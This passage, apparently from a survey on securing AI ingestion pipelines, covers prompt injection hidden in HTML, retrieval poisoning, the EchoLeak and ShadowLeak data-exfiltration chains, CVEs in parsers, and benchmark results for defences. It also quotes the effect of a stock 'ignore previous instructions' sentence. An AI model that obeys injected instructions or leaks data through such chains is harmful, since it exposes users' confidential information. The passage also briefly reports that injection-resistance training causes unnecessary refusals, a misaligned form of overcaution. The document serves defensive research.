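HTML, the language of web pages, uses tags and style rules to define what each part of a page is and how a browser should display it. The retrieval system's parser discards most of these and keeps the text. It may also keep text that a browser does not display, such as hidden elements, text placed off the edge of the screen and descriptions written for screen readers. The extracted text then has nothing to distinguish hidden text from visible text, or an advertisement from a supplier's description. Document loaders lose similar information from PDFs and Word files.

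Reducing web pages to plain text also affects research. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the older AgentDojo benchmark for supplying pages this way, with the attacker's instruction in the body of a harmless person's page. A defence then has no way to determine whether the page's owner wrote the instruction. The paper's own benchmark keeps the HTML and puts the instruction in an advertising banner, which an outsider could buy.

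The next program splits the text into passages. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) uses passages of fixed length, each overlapping the one before. With passages of 512 tokens and an overlap of 128, a new passage begins every 384 tokens, so the first covers tokens 1 to 512 and the second covers 385 to 896. If the regulator's notice runs from token 300 to token 600, neither passage contains all of it. The second starts after the words that attribute the notice to the regulator, so the rest of the notice reads like the supplier's own text.

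A retriever then ranks the passages against the user's question. Sparse retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrievers use a model to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then look for the closest match. Both methods estimate relevance regardless of who wrote the passage. A customer review that happens to use the question's wording can outrank the supplier's description, and the system may leave out a neighbouring passage that would have corrected the review. An attacker who can add pages to the collection can write them to rank highly, which researchers call *retrieval poisoning*.

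If the retrieval formatter labels a passage, the label usually describes the whole page, so the review and the advertisement both carry the supplier's web address. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the assembled prompt as a stream of tokens without boundaries, in which the model cannot distinguish text from different sources. Reserved tokens can mark all the retrieved text as a tool result, but they do not normally separate one author's text from another's within it.

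### Cleaning the text

Guo and Wei measured how well cleaning works on 6,200 pages written in the style of social media posts. They planted instructions in hidden elements, off-screen text, alt text (image descriptions), ARIA labels (names and descriptions for screen readers) and zero-width characters, and made control versions of the pages. The tests used sparse and dense retrievers and four open models, the largest being Llama-3-70B.

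The researchers switched three defences on and off. *Sanitising* removes hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes from the HTML. *Normalisation* removes zero-width characters and converts some lookalike characters to a standard form. *Citation gating* makes the model rewrite any sentence of its answer that does not cite a retrieved passage.

The table shows the share of queries in which the model followed the planted instruction, as judged by an automatic detector. The prompt in every configuration told the model not to follow instructions in retrieved text, so the first column already includes the effect of that warning.

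| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

The two cleaning steps each helped only with the hiding places they were designed for. Neither did much about ARIA labels, so the fall from 9.6% to 5.1% probably came from citation gating. The choice of retriever did not change how the defences ranked, and varying the passage length changed attack success by at most 2.2 percentage points.

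About half of the attacks that still succeeded used plain instructions in the visible text, which a cleaner is supposed to keep. Another 31% used invisible or lookalike characters inside code samples, where normalisation can miss them. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the attacker's task. Citation gating reduced the plain-instruction attacks by 78%.

Citation gating ties an answer to its sources, but it does not check whether they are accurate. If a customer review contains a false claim about the pump, the model can repeat the claim and cite the review correctly.

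The cleaning steps slowed responses only slightly. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalisation added 5. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about 2 percentage points and lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.462 to 0.450. This measure averages 1/r over all queries, where r is the position of the first relevant result. Guo and Wei call the overhead of the full set of defences negligible, but they don't separately report how much delay citation gating adds or how many answers are lost because of it.

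In a further test on 2,350 real blogs, product documents and forum pages, the researchers adapted the attacks, which succeeded 28.9% of the time with no defences and 5.4% with all three defences.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails and files that an employee can access. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack that could extract confidential data by sending the employee one email. The employee did not have to open a link or even know about the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it passed through several components:

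1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. The email read like an ordinary business request to a person, and the classifier let it through.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval system placed the email in the same prompt as internal documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential data inside a web address in its answer.
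4. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one form of link that the display code accepted.
5. The chat window loaded images automatically, so it requested the address without a click.
6. A browser rule blocked requests to unapproved sites, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data on.

The fourth step is a parser differential, with the link filter as the checker and the display code as the consumer. Retrieval, link handling, image loading and the list of approved sites were all conventional software, and a stricter rule in any of them could have stopped the attack. A better-trained model might also have refused at the third step. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces Microsoft's classification of the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses.

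Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, which required no action from customers, and published the CVE on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft also began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

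*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, fixed in July 2024, that let an attacker hide data in a link the user had to click. Amazon dealt with a comparable problem in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, counts a dozen products with this kind of flaw and attributes the risk to a combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

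Repairing the display blocks only one way for data to leak. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, an attacker hid an instruction in an email for the agent to find data in the user's inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring tools might record nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, this one classed as command injection.

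Ordinary code can work well for checking answers when what it must detect is known in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that learned from its failures. Only the output filter prevented every leak, over 15,000 attacks. The test used a few planted secrets, which are presumably much easier to recognise than confidential passages in a company's email.

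### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting*, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, is meant to restore some of the information that prompt assembly loses. The developer alters the untrusted text in a recognisable way and tells the model not to follow instructions in text altered that way. One version places delimiters around the text. Another, *datamarking*, replaces every space with a special character, so the text is marked throughout. A third encodes the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which the model must decode as it reads.

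Hines and colleagues tested documents containing an instruction to answer with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1% when the task was to summarise a document, with no loss of accuracy on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced it to 0%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, unlike GPT-4, made many more mistakes on encoded text. The researchers advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns which ones a product uses can add them to a document.

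Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that marking text with spotlighting works for a different reason, mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. If so, an attacker might find wording that still works when its tokens are broken up.

Later results for spotlighting are weaker. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, where an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, spotlighting reduced the success rate from 37.8% to 27.6% on GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the rate rose from 11.9% to 14.9% on Llama 3.3 70B. The agents completed about as many tasks with spotlighting as without it. Li and colleagues describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, so their test provides little evidence about datamarking or encoding.

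### Separate channels for instructions and data

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) apply the usual remedy for SQL injection to language models and call the design *structured queries*. A front end takes the developer's prompt and the untrusted data as separate inputs, puts reserved tokens between them and deletes any imitation of those tokens from the data.

The model also needs training to respect the separation. Chen and colleagues left at least half of the training examples unchanged. In the remaining examples that included data, they added a second instruction to the data but kept the correct answer to the original prompt, so the model learned to ignore the added instruction.

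An attack counted as successful if the model printed a particular word. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on the two trained models, compared with up to 96% without the defence. Attacks that a computer optimised for each prompt succeeded more often. One type, which needs access to the model's internals, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Answer quality did not fall measurably on Llama and fell by about one point on Mistral.

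The comparison with databases is limited because a database's code guarantees that it will not run data as a command, whereas training only makes a model less likely to do so. OpenAI used a related method, with several levels of authority, to train GPT-4o mini. In the 2026 tests described below, attacks on that model still succeeded about half the time when it had no other defence.

Meta SecAlign is a newer model trained on the same principle. Li and colleagues found that attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on their own benchmark, where it completed 55% of the tasks. The model it was built from completed only 10%, which makes their attack success rates hard to compare, because an agent that fails early may never reach the planted instruction. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences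 that did best against fixed attacks, including Meta SecAlign, let up to 50% of attacks succeed when attackers adapted.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that training models to resist prompt attacks can teach them shortcuts that lead to unnecessary refusals and poorer performance on harmless inputs.

### Stopping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, assumes that untrusted text may fool a model and limits what can happen if it does. One model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program. A second model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, information that ordinary prompt assembly discards.

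Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The planner writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them and sends the result. An instruction hidden in the notes could make the summary false, but it could not add a second email, because the planner never reads the notes. Developers can also add policies, such as one against sending private data to anyone without permission to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the design treats the model as a black box, so it can work with commercial models that customers cannot retrain.

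The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages and the third coordinated them. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database then made the messaging agent email private data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and for values from tools.

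In tests with five models, CaMeL lowered the share of 112 professional tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and 0% with the separate channels. The test used a fixed set of attacks, none of which worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

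Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without security policies, and those policies can make CaMeL much less useful. With policies on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). It completed none of Li and colleagues' 60 tasks, because each requires the agent to change its plan after reading something.

### The remedies against an attacker who adapts

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests examples of most of these approaches against the same attacker, a program that revises its planted text based on whether each attempt worked. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The table gives the results for an older and a newer model on 57 tasks from AgentDojo. Task completion was measured without an attack. DataFilter uses a model to remove instructions from retrieved text, and PIGuard is a classifier that blocks text it labels as an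 injection. Progent restricts which tools the agent may use. ROPE checks whether sensitive values, such as a payment recipient, can be traced to the user.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini: attack success | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini: attack success | GPT-5.4 mini: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| Spotlighting | 46.8% | 59.6% | 5.4% | 70.2% |
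| DataFilter | 33.4% | 64.9% | 4.6% | 71.9% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% |
| ROPE | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |

Each of the 57 tasks is worth 1.8 percentage points, so small differences in completion mean little. PIGuard blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini but missed 28% of the adapted ones, and it also removed text that the agent needed. The three designs that restrict actions were much more secure on GPT-4o mini, and two of them cost far less than CaMeL.

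The risk of attack also depends on how much the user delegates. Some requests specify the whole action, such as changing an address to one given in the request. Others leave the action to the retrieved text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases and 54.2% of cases where the text determined the action. When the user has asked the agent to follow instructions from a web page, a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little basis for telling the attacker's instructions from the rest. CaMeL avoids this risk by not letting the page choose the action, so it cannot do tasks that require the agent to follow the page's instructions.

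Progent had little effect on task completion in shorter tasks, but in Li and colleagues' benchmark of longer ones, it reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 53.3% to 6.7% because its restrictions gradually blocked tools that the agent needed. ROPE did better when Ma and colleagues tested it on the same tasks with GPT-4o mini. Completion fell only from 46.7% to 43.3%, while attack success fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so it still needs an independent test.

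## Ordinary software flaws in parsers, decoders and serializers

CaMeL and similar designs limit what a deceived model can do. They do not help if a malformed photograph lets an attacker run commands on the server that processes it, because the attacker then does not need the model. The flaws in this section are mistakes that a maintainer can correct, unlike a disagreement between two correct parsers.

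### How a file can compromise a machine

*Memory corruption* occurs when a program writes outside the memory it set aside for some data, as in the image decoder mentioned at the start, or uses memory it has already released. Either mistake can let an attacker run code.

*XML external-entity injection* abuses a feature that lets an XML document include content from outside itself. As Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* explains, that content can be a file or web address, so a parser that doesn't restrict the feature may read the server's private files or contact other machines.

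*Path traversal* lets an attacker use a file name or path to get outside the folder a program should stay in. BeyondMachines' *Critical Path Traversal Flaw in Unstructured.io AI Library Enables Remote Code Execution* describes one such flaw, CVE-2025-64712, in a library that turns PDFs, emails and images into data for AI systems.

*Server-side request forgery* lets attackers make a server send requests to addresses they choose, including internal services they cannot reach directly. Action1's *CVE-2026-82268* lists both this flaw and a path traversal flaw in the document-parsing interface of Qwen-Agent, a framework for building agents. The interface required no login.

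*Unsafe deserialization* is a flaw in programs that save objects as data and rebuild them later. If an attacker supplies the data, rebuilding the objects can run the attacker's code, as with the pickle files mentioned at the start. *Docling RCE* (Lumelsky, 2026) reports that Docling, a widely used document parser, had this flaw (CVE-2026-24009) because of how it loaded data with the PyYAML library.

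### Disclosed cases along the ingestion path

The table lists five flaws in programs that prepare a model's input or store its output. Severity scores, from 0 to 10, reflect how easily an attacker could reach a flaw and how much damage it could do, but not how likely an attack is.

| Component | CVE | Kind of flaw | Vulnerable versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Tika (text extractor) | CVE-2025-66516 | XML external entities | Core 1.13 to 3.2.1 | Core 3.2.2 | 10.0 |
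| vLLM (media decoding) | CVE-2026-22778 | Memory corruption | 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 | 0.14.1 | 9.8 |
| llama.cpp (tokenizer) | CVE-2025-52566 | Memory corruption | Before build b5721 | b5721 | 8.6 |
| LangChain (serializer) | CVE-2025-68664 | Unsafe deserialization | Before 0.3.81, and 1.0.0 to before 1.2.5 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 | 9.3 |
| Pillow (image library) | CVE-2026-112900 | Command injection | 2.6.0 to 12.3.0 | 13.0.0 | 9.2 |

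Tika, a Java library that extracts text from many kinds of document, had a flaw in how it handled XML inside PDFs. An earlier report, CVE-2025-54988, named Tika's PDF module, so users could reasonably have upgraded only that. Writing for the project, Allison explained in *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) that the faulty code was in Tika's core, so those users were still vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Critical XXE Bug CVE-2025-66516* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score. The US cybersecurity agency CISA classified it as having a public proof of concept, the category between no known exploitation and active exploitation, according to MITRE's *Apache Tika core, Apache Tika parsers, Apache Tika PDF parser module* (2025).

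An attacker could run commands on a server using vLLM, a program for serving models, by combining two flaws. The first was that when vLLM could not read an image, it returned an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses to make memory corruption harder to exploit. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* estimates that the leak cut the number of addresses an attacker would have to try from 4 billion to about eight. The second flaw was an overflow in a JPEG 2000 decoder that vLLM got from the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. Without the leak, the overflow would probably have caused crashes much more often than a takeover.

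GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reports that the flaw affects only servers running a video model. It also warns that vLLM requires no login by default and that turning on its API key left one vulnerable route open. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) listed no known exploitation but classed the attack as automatable.

The flaw in llama.cpp, a program that runs models on people's own computers, was in its tokenizer, which confused signed and unsigned numbers, much as Android's verifier had. OSV's *llama.cpp tokenizer signed vs. unsigned heap overflow* describes how specially prepared text could make the program write past the end of its allocated memory. Converting every upload to plain text would not have removed this risk. The severity score is based on an attack that happens on the victim's own machine and needs some action from a user, so a public service that passes strangers' text to llama.cpp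 might be more exposed than the score indicates. MITRE (2025) recorded a proof of concept in June 2025 and classed the attack as not automatable.

LangChain, a framework for building agents, saves objects as structured data and marks its own objects with a reserved key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) explains that its saving functions did not escape this key when it appeared in user data, so LangChain later rebuilt that data as one of its own objects. Chat templates have the same problem with prompts instead of saved files.

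The attacker does not need direct access to LangChain. Positive Technologies' *Langchain · Langchain · CVE-2025-68664* notes that a prompt injection can get the model to produce the dangerous structure in its response, which the framework then saves and reloads. The attacker could then steal secrets, such as passwords stored in the server's settings, and possibly execute code. INCIBE scores the flaw at 9.3, while the individual ratings that NVD (2025) published work out to 8.2, mainly because NVD assumed the damage would stay within LangChain.

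The LangChain update also changed some defaults. According to Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, LangChain no longer reads secrets from the server's settings when it loads an object, and it blocks a type of template that can run Python code. Developers who rely on either feature have to turn it back on.

The most recent case is Pillow, a Python image library that most machine-learning projects install. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) cites an estimate of 436 million downloads a month. To open EPS images, Pillow passed the file's name unchecked to a separate program, Ghostscript, which could interpret a malicious name as instructions. Pillow's maintainers rated the flaw moderate because an attacker has to control the file name, while the CVE record gives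 it a score of 9.2 out of 10. The more realistic rating depends on how a product handles file names, since a service that renames every upload is much safer than one that keeps the user's file name.

Version 13.0.0, released on 16 October 2026, also fixed a flaw in Pillow's handling of the FlashPix format that may matter more for AI products. Just opening a crafted image could run an attacker's command if a certain optional package was present. Pillow identifies these images by their content, so allowing only certain file extensions would not have blocked them.

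No attacks on the Pillow flaws were known when The Hacker News described them, but attackers have exploited other AI software. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on 1 September that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768 against Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. That flaw lets someone run Python code on the server without logging in, so an attacker who can connect to the server has little reason to hide malicious content in a document.

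### Counting flaws in tool servers

Individual CVEs do not show how common such flaws are. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 273 open-source servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It found 253 reproducible bugs in 118 servers, 43% of those tested.

ToFu is a fuzzer that uses the tool descriptions servers give to models, such as a statement that a tool reads only files in a workspace. GPT-4.1 reads the description, chooses suitable checks from a fixed set of 74 and suggests some starting inputs. The fuzzer then calls the tool with correctly formatted but hostile inputs for 60 seconds, typically about 45 times a second. Without further input from GPT-4.1, it reports a bug if the tool does something forbidden, such as opening a file outside the workspace, or accepts an input that it should have refused.

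This method finds flaws that crash testing misses, because a tool can read the wrong file without crashing. It also treats everything the model sends as hostile because, as Ananto and colleagues point out, a web page or document may have influenced the model's request.

The fuzzer initially reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers rejected 103 after checking them by hand and merged 152 duplicates. The rest fell into these classes:

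| Kind of flaw | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Returning hostile text without making it safe | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Inserting false entries in a log | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
| Leaking data | 5 |
| Running operating-system commands | 3 |
| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

More than two-thirds of the bugs involve unsafe output or log entries, which usually do harm only if another program or person later trusts that text. Path traversal, a more direct danger, accounts for a quarter. Only three bugs let an attacker run system commands, so "118 vulnerable servers" does not mean that an attacker could take over 118 machines.

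The 43% also applies to an unusual group of servers. Ananto and colleagues started with 13,875 catalogue entries and selected Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten stars on GitHub. Of these, 1,404 offered at least one tool. Many would not install, crashed on starting, or needed an account or another service, which left 273. Servers that handle private accounts are therefore under-represented. Some of the 273 barely ran. On one server, the fuzzer tried all 123 tools and only one ever succeeded, because the others failed at login, so a clean result for a server like that is weak evidence that it has no flaws.

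Other scanners gave very different results on the same 273 servers. Cisco's scanner flagged 46, GitHub's CodeQL flagged 95 and a code review by Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. Only 71 of Sonnet's 119 were among the 118 servers with confirmed bugs. Together, the six methods flagged 206 servers, but many of those alerts concern poor coding practice or tools that are merely powerful.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. Another scanner, VIPER-MCP, confirmed exploits in 11 servers. ToFu found nothing in four of them, and in each of those four the exploited tool is meant to run code or commands that its caller supplies. Ananto and colleagues reasonably don't count this as a bug, but it may be more dangerous than most of the 253 bugs they did count if the tool is connected to an agent that reads email.

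ToFu detected 231 of the bugs within its standard 60 seconds per tool, and longer runs on 34 servers found 22 more. The standard test is short enough for a developer to run before every release.

### What AI-driven bug finding has changed

AI systems now find bugs in widely used media and document libraries. Anthropic found one of the JPEG flaws that Pillow fixed in October, CVE-2026-112403, while using Claude to study open-source software. The security firm Ada Logics then validated the finding by hand. The Hacker News describes this as part of an effort that has found hundreds of flaws in open-source libraries. Hackread's *16 Critical Risks Found in Foxit and Apryse PDF Platforms* describes how researchers found some flaws in the two companies' PDF products by hand, taught the patterns to an AI agent and let it search the rest. The agent found 13 categories of vulnerability.

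Many old bugs probably remain undiscovered. Another flaw that Pillow fixed in October, in code for saving TIFF images, dated from 2013. Pillow published security fixes in February, April, July and October 2026, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to that pace. Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026) credits named people for reporting flaws, who may or may not have used AI.

Attackers can use the same methods. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a flaw in MONAI Label and gained full control of a university server. No patched release was available when the report appeared in November.

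AI may also shorten the time defenders have to install a fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. In open-source software, the fix is a clue because anyone can compare the old and new code. Ghostscript's developer, Artifex, fixed a serious flaw on 8 September 2026, but the CVE appeared only in November. For about two months, an attacker could have studied the fix while organisations that rely on CVE alerts had no warning, though there are no reports that anyone did.

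### How well the standard remedies work

*Sandboxed parsing* runs a parser with restricted access to the rest of the machine. The Ghostscript flaw, CVE-2026-125396, shows why it matters where the restriction is enforced. Ghostscript has a built-in mode that should stop a document from running commands or reading other files, but a memory corruption bug lets a crafted document turn this mode off. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) reports that the security firm pwn.ai used the flaw to run commands through about ten common applications. In one, a webmail program, the recipient only had to open the message.

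In every test, the command ran under the low-privilege account that rendered the file, so the operating system's limits still applied after Ghostscript's own limits had failed. A safer design would run the parser in a separate process with no network connection, no passwords and access only to the file it is reading. This would also have blocked much of the damage from the Tika flaw, since external entities give an attacker little when the parser cannot reach anything valuable. Time and memory limits would reduce the harm from files designed to make a parser run forever or fill the server's memory, which Pillow had to guard against in both April and July.

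Sandboxing is less effective for LangChain, because the application that rebuilds saved objects may need the same secrets an attacker wants. It is similarly limited for tool servers, because a tool for managing files must be able to change them. Four of the servers that Ananto and colleagues tested affected the test computer itself, including one that deleted files outside its workspace and another that closed terminal sessions it did not own. An operator can restrict such a server to one folder, but the agent can still damage the contents of that folder.

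*Memory-safe languages* prevent most memory corruption by checking how a program uses memory. They would have helped with the vLLM, llama.cpp and Ghostscript flaws, but rewriting old code is slow. Artifex is moving the vulnerable step in Ghostscript to safer code, and Ken Sharp, the developer who handled the fix, called the old version "well known to be a vulnerability, but difficult to eradicate". An application written in Python is still exposed if it calls decoders written in C, as vLLM and Pillow do.

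Many of the flaws would remain after a rewrite in a memory-safe language. Tika is written in Java, which is memory-safe, and the LangChain flaw is in Python code. All 253 bugs in the MCP study came from Python and JavaScript servers, and none of the classes that Ananto and colleagues list is memory corruption. For agent frameworks and tool servers, checking paths, addresses and saved data is likely to prevent more flaws than changing the programming language.

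*Component inventories* record which software a product contains, so its operator can check whether a new CVE applies. They need to include components that come with other components. Kodem's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) traces the vLLM overflow to a bundled video-decoding component that an operator might not have known about. Ghostscript is even easier to overlook, because image libraries such as Pillow and ImageMagick can start it without the application's developer ever calling it. For Tika, an inventory would have to list more than the PDF module, because that module could be patched while the system was still vulnerable.

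An inventory can also cause false alarms. A vLLM server without a video model was not vulnerable, and Pillow's EPS flaw matters only where Ghostscript is present. Operators therefore need to know which components an uploaded file can reach, which is harder to record than version numbers.

Fast patching works only if the fix is complete and reaches the right copy of the program. In February 2026, Coopersmith announced a fix for a memory corruption flaw in Pillow (*Pillow 12.1.1 released with fix for CVE-2026-25990*, 2026). The new checks missed very large numbers, so even users who installed the fix immediately remained vulnerable until Pillow 12.2.0 corrected it seven weeks later, in April (*12.2.0 (2026-04-01)*, 2026).

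Updating the operating system does not update a separate copy of Ghostscript inside a container or application. Debian still listed the Debian 12 version as vulnerable in November, and fixes for several releases of Amazon Linux were pending. WordPress had closed its own route to Ghostscript in August, but other programs on the same server could still reach the flaw.

Where no patch is available, an operator can stop accepting the affected files. BeyondMachines recommends turning off attachment processing for anyone who cannot update Unstructured immediately. Removing decoders that a product does not need is a more lasting measure. An email assistant that never reads EPS images does not need Ghostscript, and removing Ghostscript would have protected it from both the EPS flaw in Pillow and the sandbox escape.

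## Whether the flaws carry across models and whether model testing finds them

An attack through a file usually has to get through delivery, recovery and action, so its chance of success is a product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(delivery) × P(recovery | delivery) × P(action | recovery),

where the vertical bar means "given". Training a model can change the second and third terms but usually not the first, because the ingestion path has finished its work before the model starts. The claim that glue-code flaws carry across models whatever their training is close to true for delivery, partly true for recovery and mostly false for action.

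Some flaws can cause harm without all three stages. A decoder bug can let an attacker take over a server with a malformed image, and a model can repeat a false number from a PDF's text layer.

### Delivery depends on the software

Liu and Ming's tests of commercial services come close to a controlled experiment on whether extraction gaps depend on the model or on the service that delivers it. Three Anthropic models of very different ability exposed the same 15 gaps, while GPT-5.4 exposed four fewer through Microsoft's cloud than through OpenAI's own API.

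A flaw that doesn't depend on the model can still be limited to certain products. The services exposed different gaps, so an attack that works on one vendor's service may fail on another's. Such a flaw affects the models that share the faulty software, which can be a large group because many developers use the same libraries. The decoder flaw in vLLM, for instance, put a server at risk no matter which company had trained the video model it was running.

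Choosing a model also determines part of the ingestion path, because each model comes with its own input size, tokenizer and chat template. Lohn's picture of a sloth became a shark when resized for one classifier and a boat when resized for another. Replacing a model may therefore change the input that reaches it, even if the rest of the product stays the same.

### Recovery and action depend on the model too

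Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products to find their weaknesses. They point out that larger models can often understand text in encodings such as base64, while smaller models may not. They advise against spending time testing such "capability constrained" models with these encodings. That is a reasonable way to ration effort, but the protection a model gets from not understanding encoded text may disappear when the developer upgrades the model, even if the glue code doesn't change.

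The clearest comparison of how models act on injected instructions comes from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that assumes the attacker's instruction reaches the model. It gave agents tool results that contained the instruction and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried it out, excluding runs with unusable output. (Qiusi Zhan led this study, and Yan Zhan led the one on reserved tokens.) Every agent faced the same 1,054 cases. Among agents that gave usable output more than half the time, the attack success rate ranged from 3.4% for OpenOrca-Mistral to 86.9% for Llama2-70B.

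The same change to an attack could even have opposite effects on different models. Adding a stock sentence that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions roughly doubled the success rate on GPT-4, from 23.6% to 47.0%, but cut it from 11.4% to 3.4% on Claude-2. A version of GPT-4 with additional training in tool use was much harder to attack. Its rate was 6.6% without the added sentence and 7.1% with it.

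Those models are now old, but newer ones still differ. In 2026, Zhan and colleagues found on the same benchmark that reserved tokens accounted for most of an attack's success on three model families, but for much less of it on Qwen3-8B unless its reasoning was turned off. Models can also read a hidden instruction without following it, as Gemini 3 Flash usually did in the web-agent tests.

More capable models are not consistently safer or more vulnerable. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection worked. But in the later AutoDojo tests, attacks succeeded far less often on GPT-5.4 mini than on the older GPT-4o mini.

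Flaws in the resizer and the model can also interact. Gao and colleagues found that most defences against image-scaling attacks lost their effect when the attacker also exploited the classifier behind the resizer. How well such a defence works therefore depends partly on the model it protects.

### What ignoring the preprocessor cost an attacker

Before AI agents were common, researchers attacking image classifiers had already found that a complete system differs from the model alone. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studies attackers who can submit images and see only the resulting label. These attackers look for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Researchers had mostly tested such attacks on classifiers alone, but a real service often crops, resizes or compresses an image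 before classifying it.

If t is this preprocessor and f is the classifier, the service computes f(t(x)) for an image x. Many different images become identical after preprocessing, so an attacker who queries two of them learns nothing new from the second. An attacker who does not know about t wastes many queries this way.

The table gives the average size of the change that one attack needed, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A smaller number means a more effective attack. The cropping test reduced images from 256 to 224 pixels per side, and the resizing tests shrank them from 1,024 to 224.

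| Preprocessor | Attack that ignores it | Attack that accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
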